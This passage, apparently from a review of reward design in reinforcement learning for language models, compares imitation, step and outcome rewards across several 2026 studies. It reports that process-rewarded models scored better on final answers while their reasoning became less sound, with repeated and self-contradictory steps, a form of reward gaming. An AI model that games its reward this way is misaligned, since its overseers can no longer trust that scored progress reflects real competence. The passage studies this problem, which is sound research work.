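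The content of the reward mattered more for the other models. Without the halfway checkpoint, the reward was just as dense, but average win rates fell to between 42% and 49%, so the policies became worse than before. Putting the value terms back into the reward lowered most win rates by 2 to 7 points, although it should leave the best policy unchanged. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the estimated values.

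The reward measures resemblance to the examples rather than success at a task. Li and colleagues prove that when a policy improves under this reward, its improvement under the reward that explains the examples is smaller by at most 2H times the largest error on any token, where H is the response length in tokens. With 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the improvement could be smaller by 10, so the guarantee is weak for long responses.

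### Comparisons at equal budgets

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared step and outcome rewards under otherwise identical conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 580 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with five sampled answers per problem. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct answer. The step reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched a reference solution, with a penalty for overlong answers.

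| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

The process reward alone did best, even though the test counted only final answers. But this reward used more information than the outcome reward, because it drew on the reference solution's intermediate results. It also needed no learned judge, so it avoided the errors that worried DeepSeek. Because the reward was a single number for the whole answer, the result is stronger evidence for graded feedback than for feedback at each step.

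The reasoning did not improve along with the final answers. On a sample of 45 problems, 56% of solutions were logically sound before training, compared with 40% after outcome-only training and 22% after process-only training. The process-trained solutions also differed more in length from the reference solutions. The paper's abstract describes the reasoning as more valid and closer to the reference length, contrary to the paper's figures. Palandye and colleagues found that the process-trained model often repeated steps or contradicted itself, as one might expect when each correct calculation is rewarded.

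*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a learned process reward on top of an outcome reward. Its method, PROGRS, uses the step scores mainly when the outcome rewards for a group of answers are uninformative, for example because all the answers failed. With eight answers per problem, PROGRS generally matched or beat DAPO, an outcome-only method, with 16. However, this comparison counts only the policy's answers, not all the computation needed to score every step with the process reward model. The paper acknowledges that this scoring can make training require substantially more computation than training on outcomes alone.
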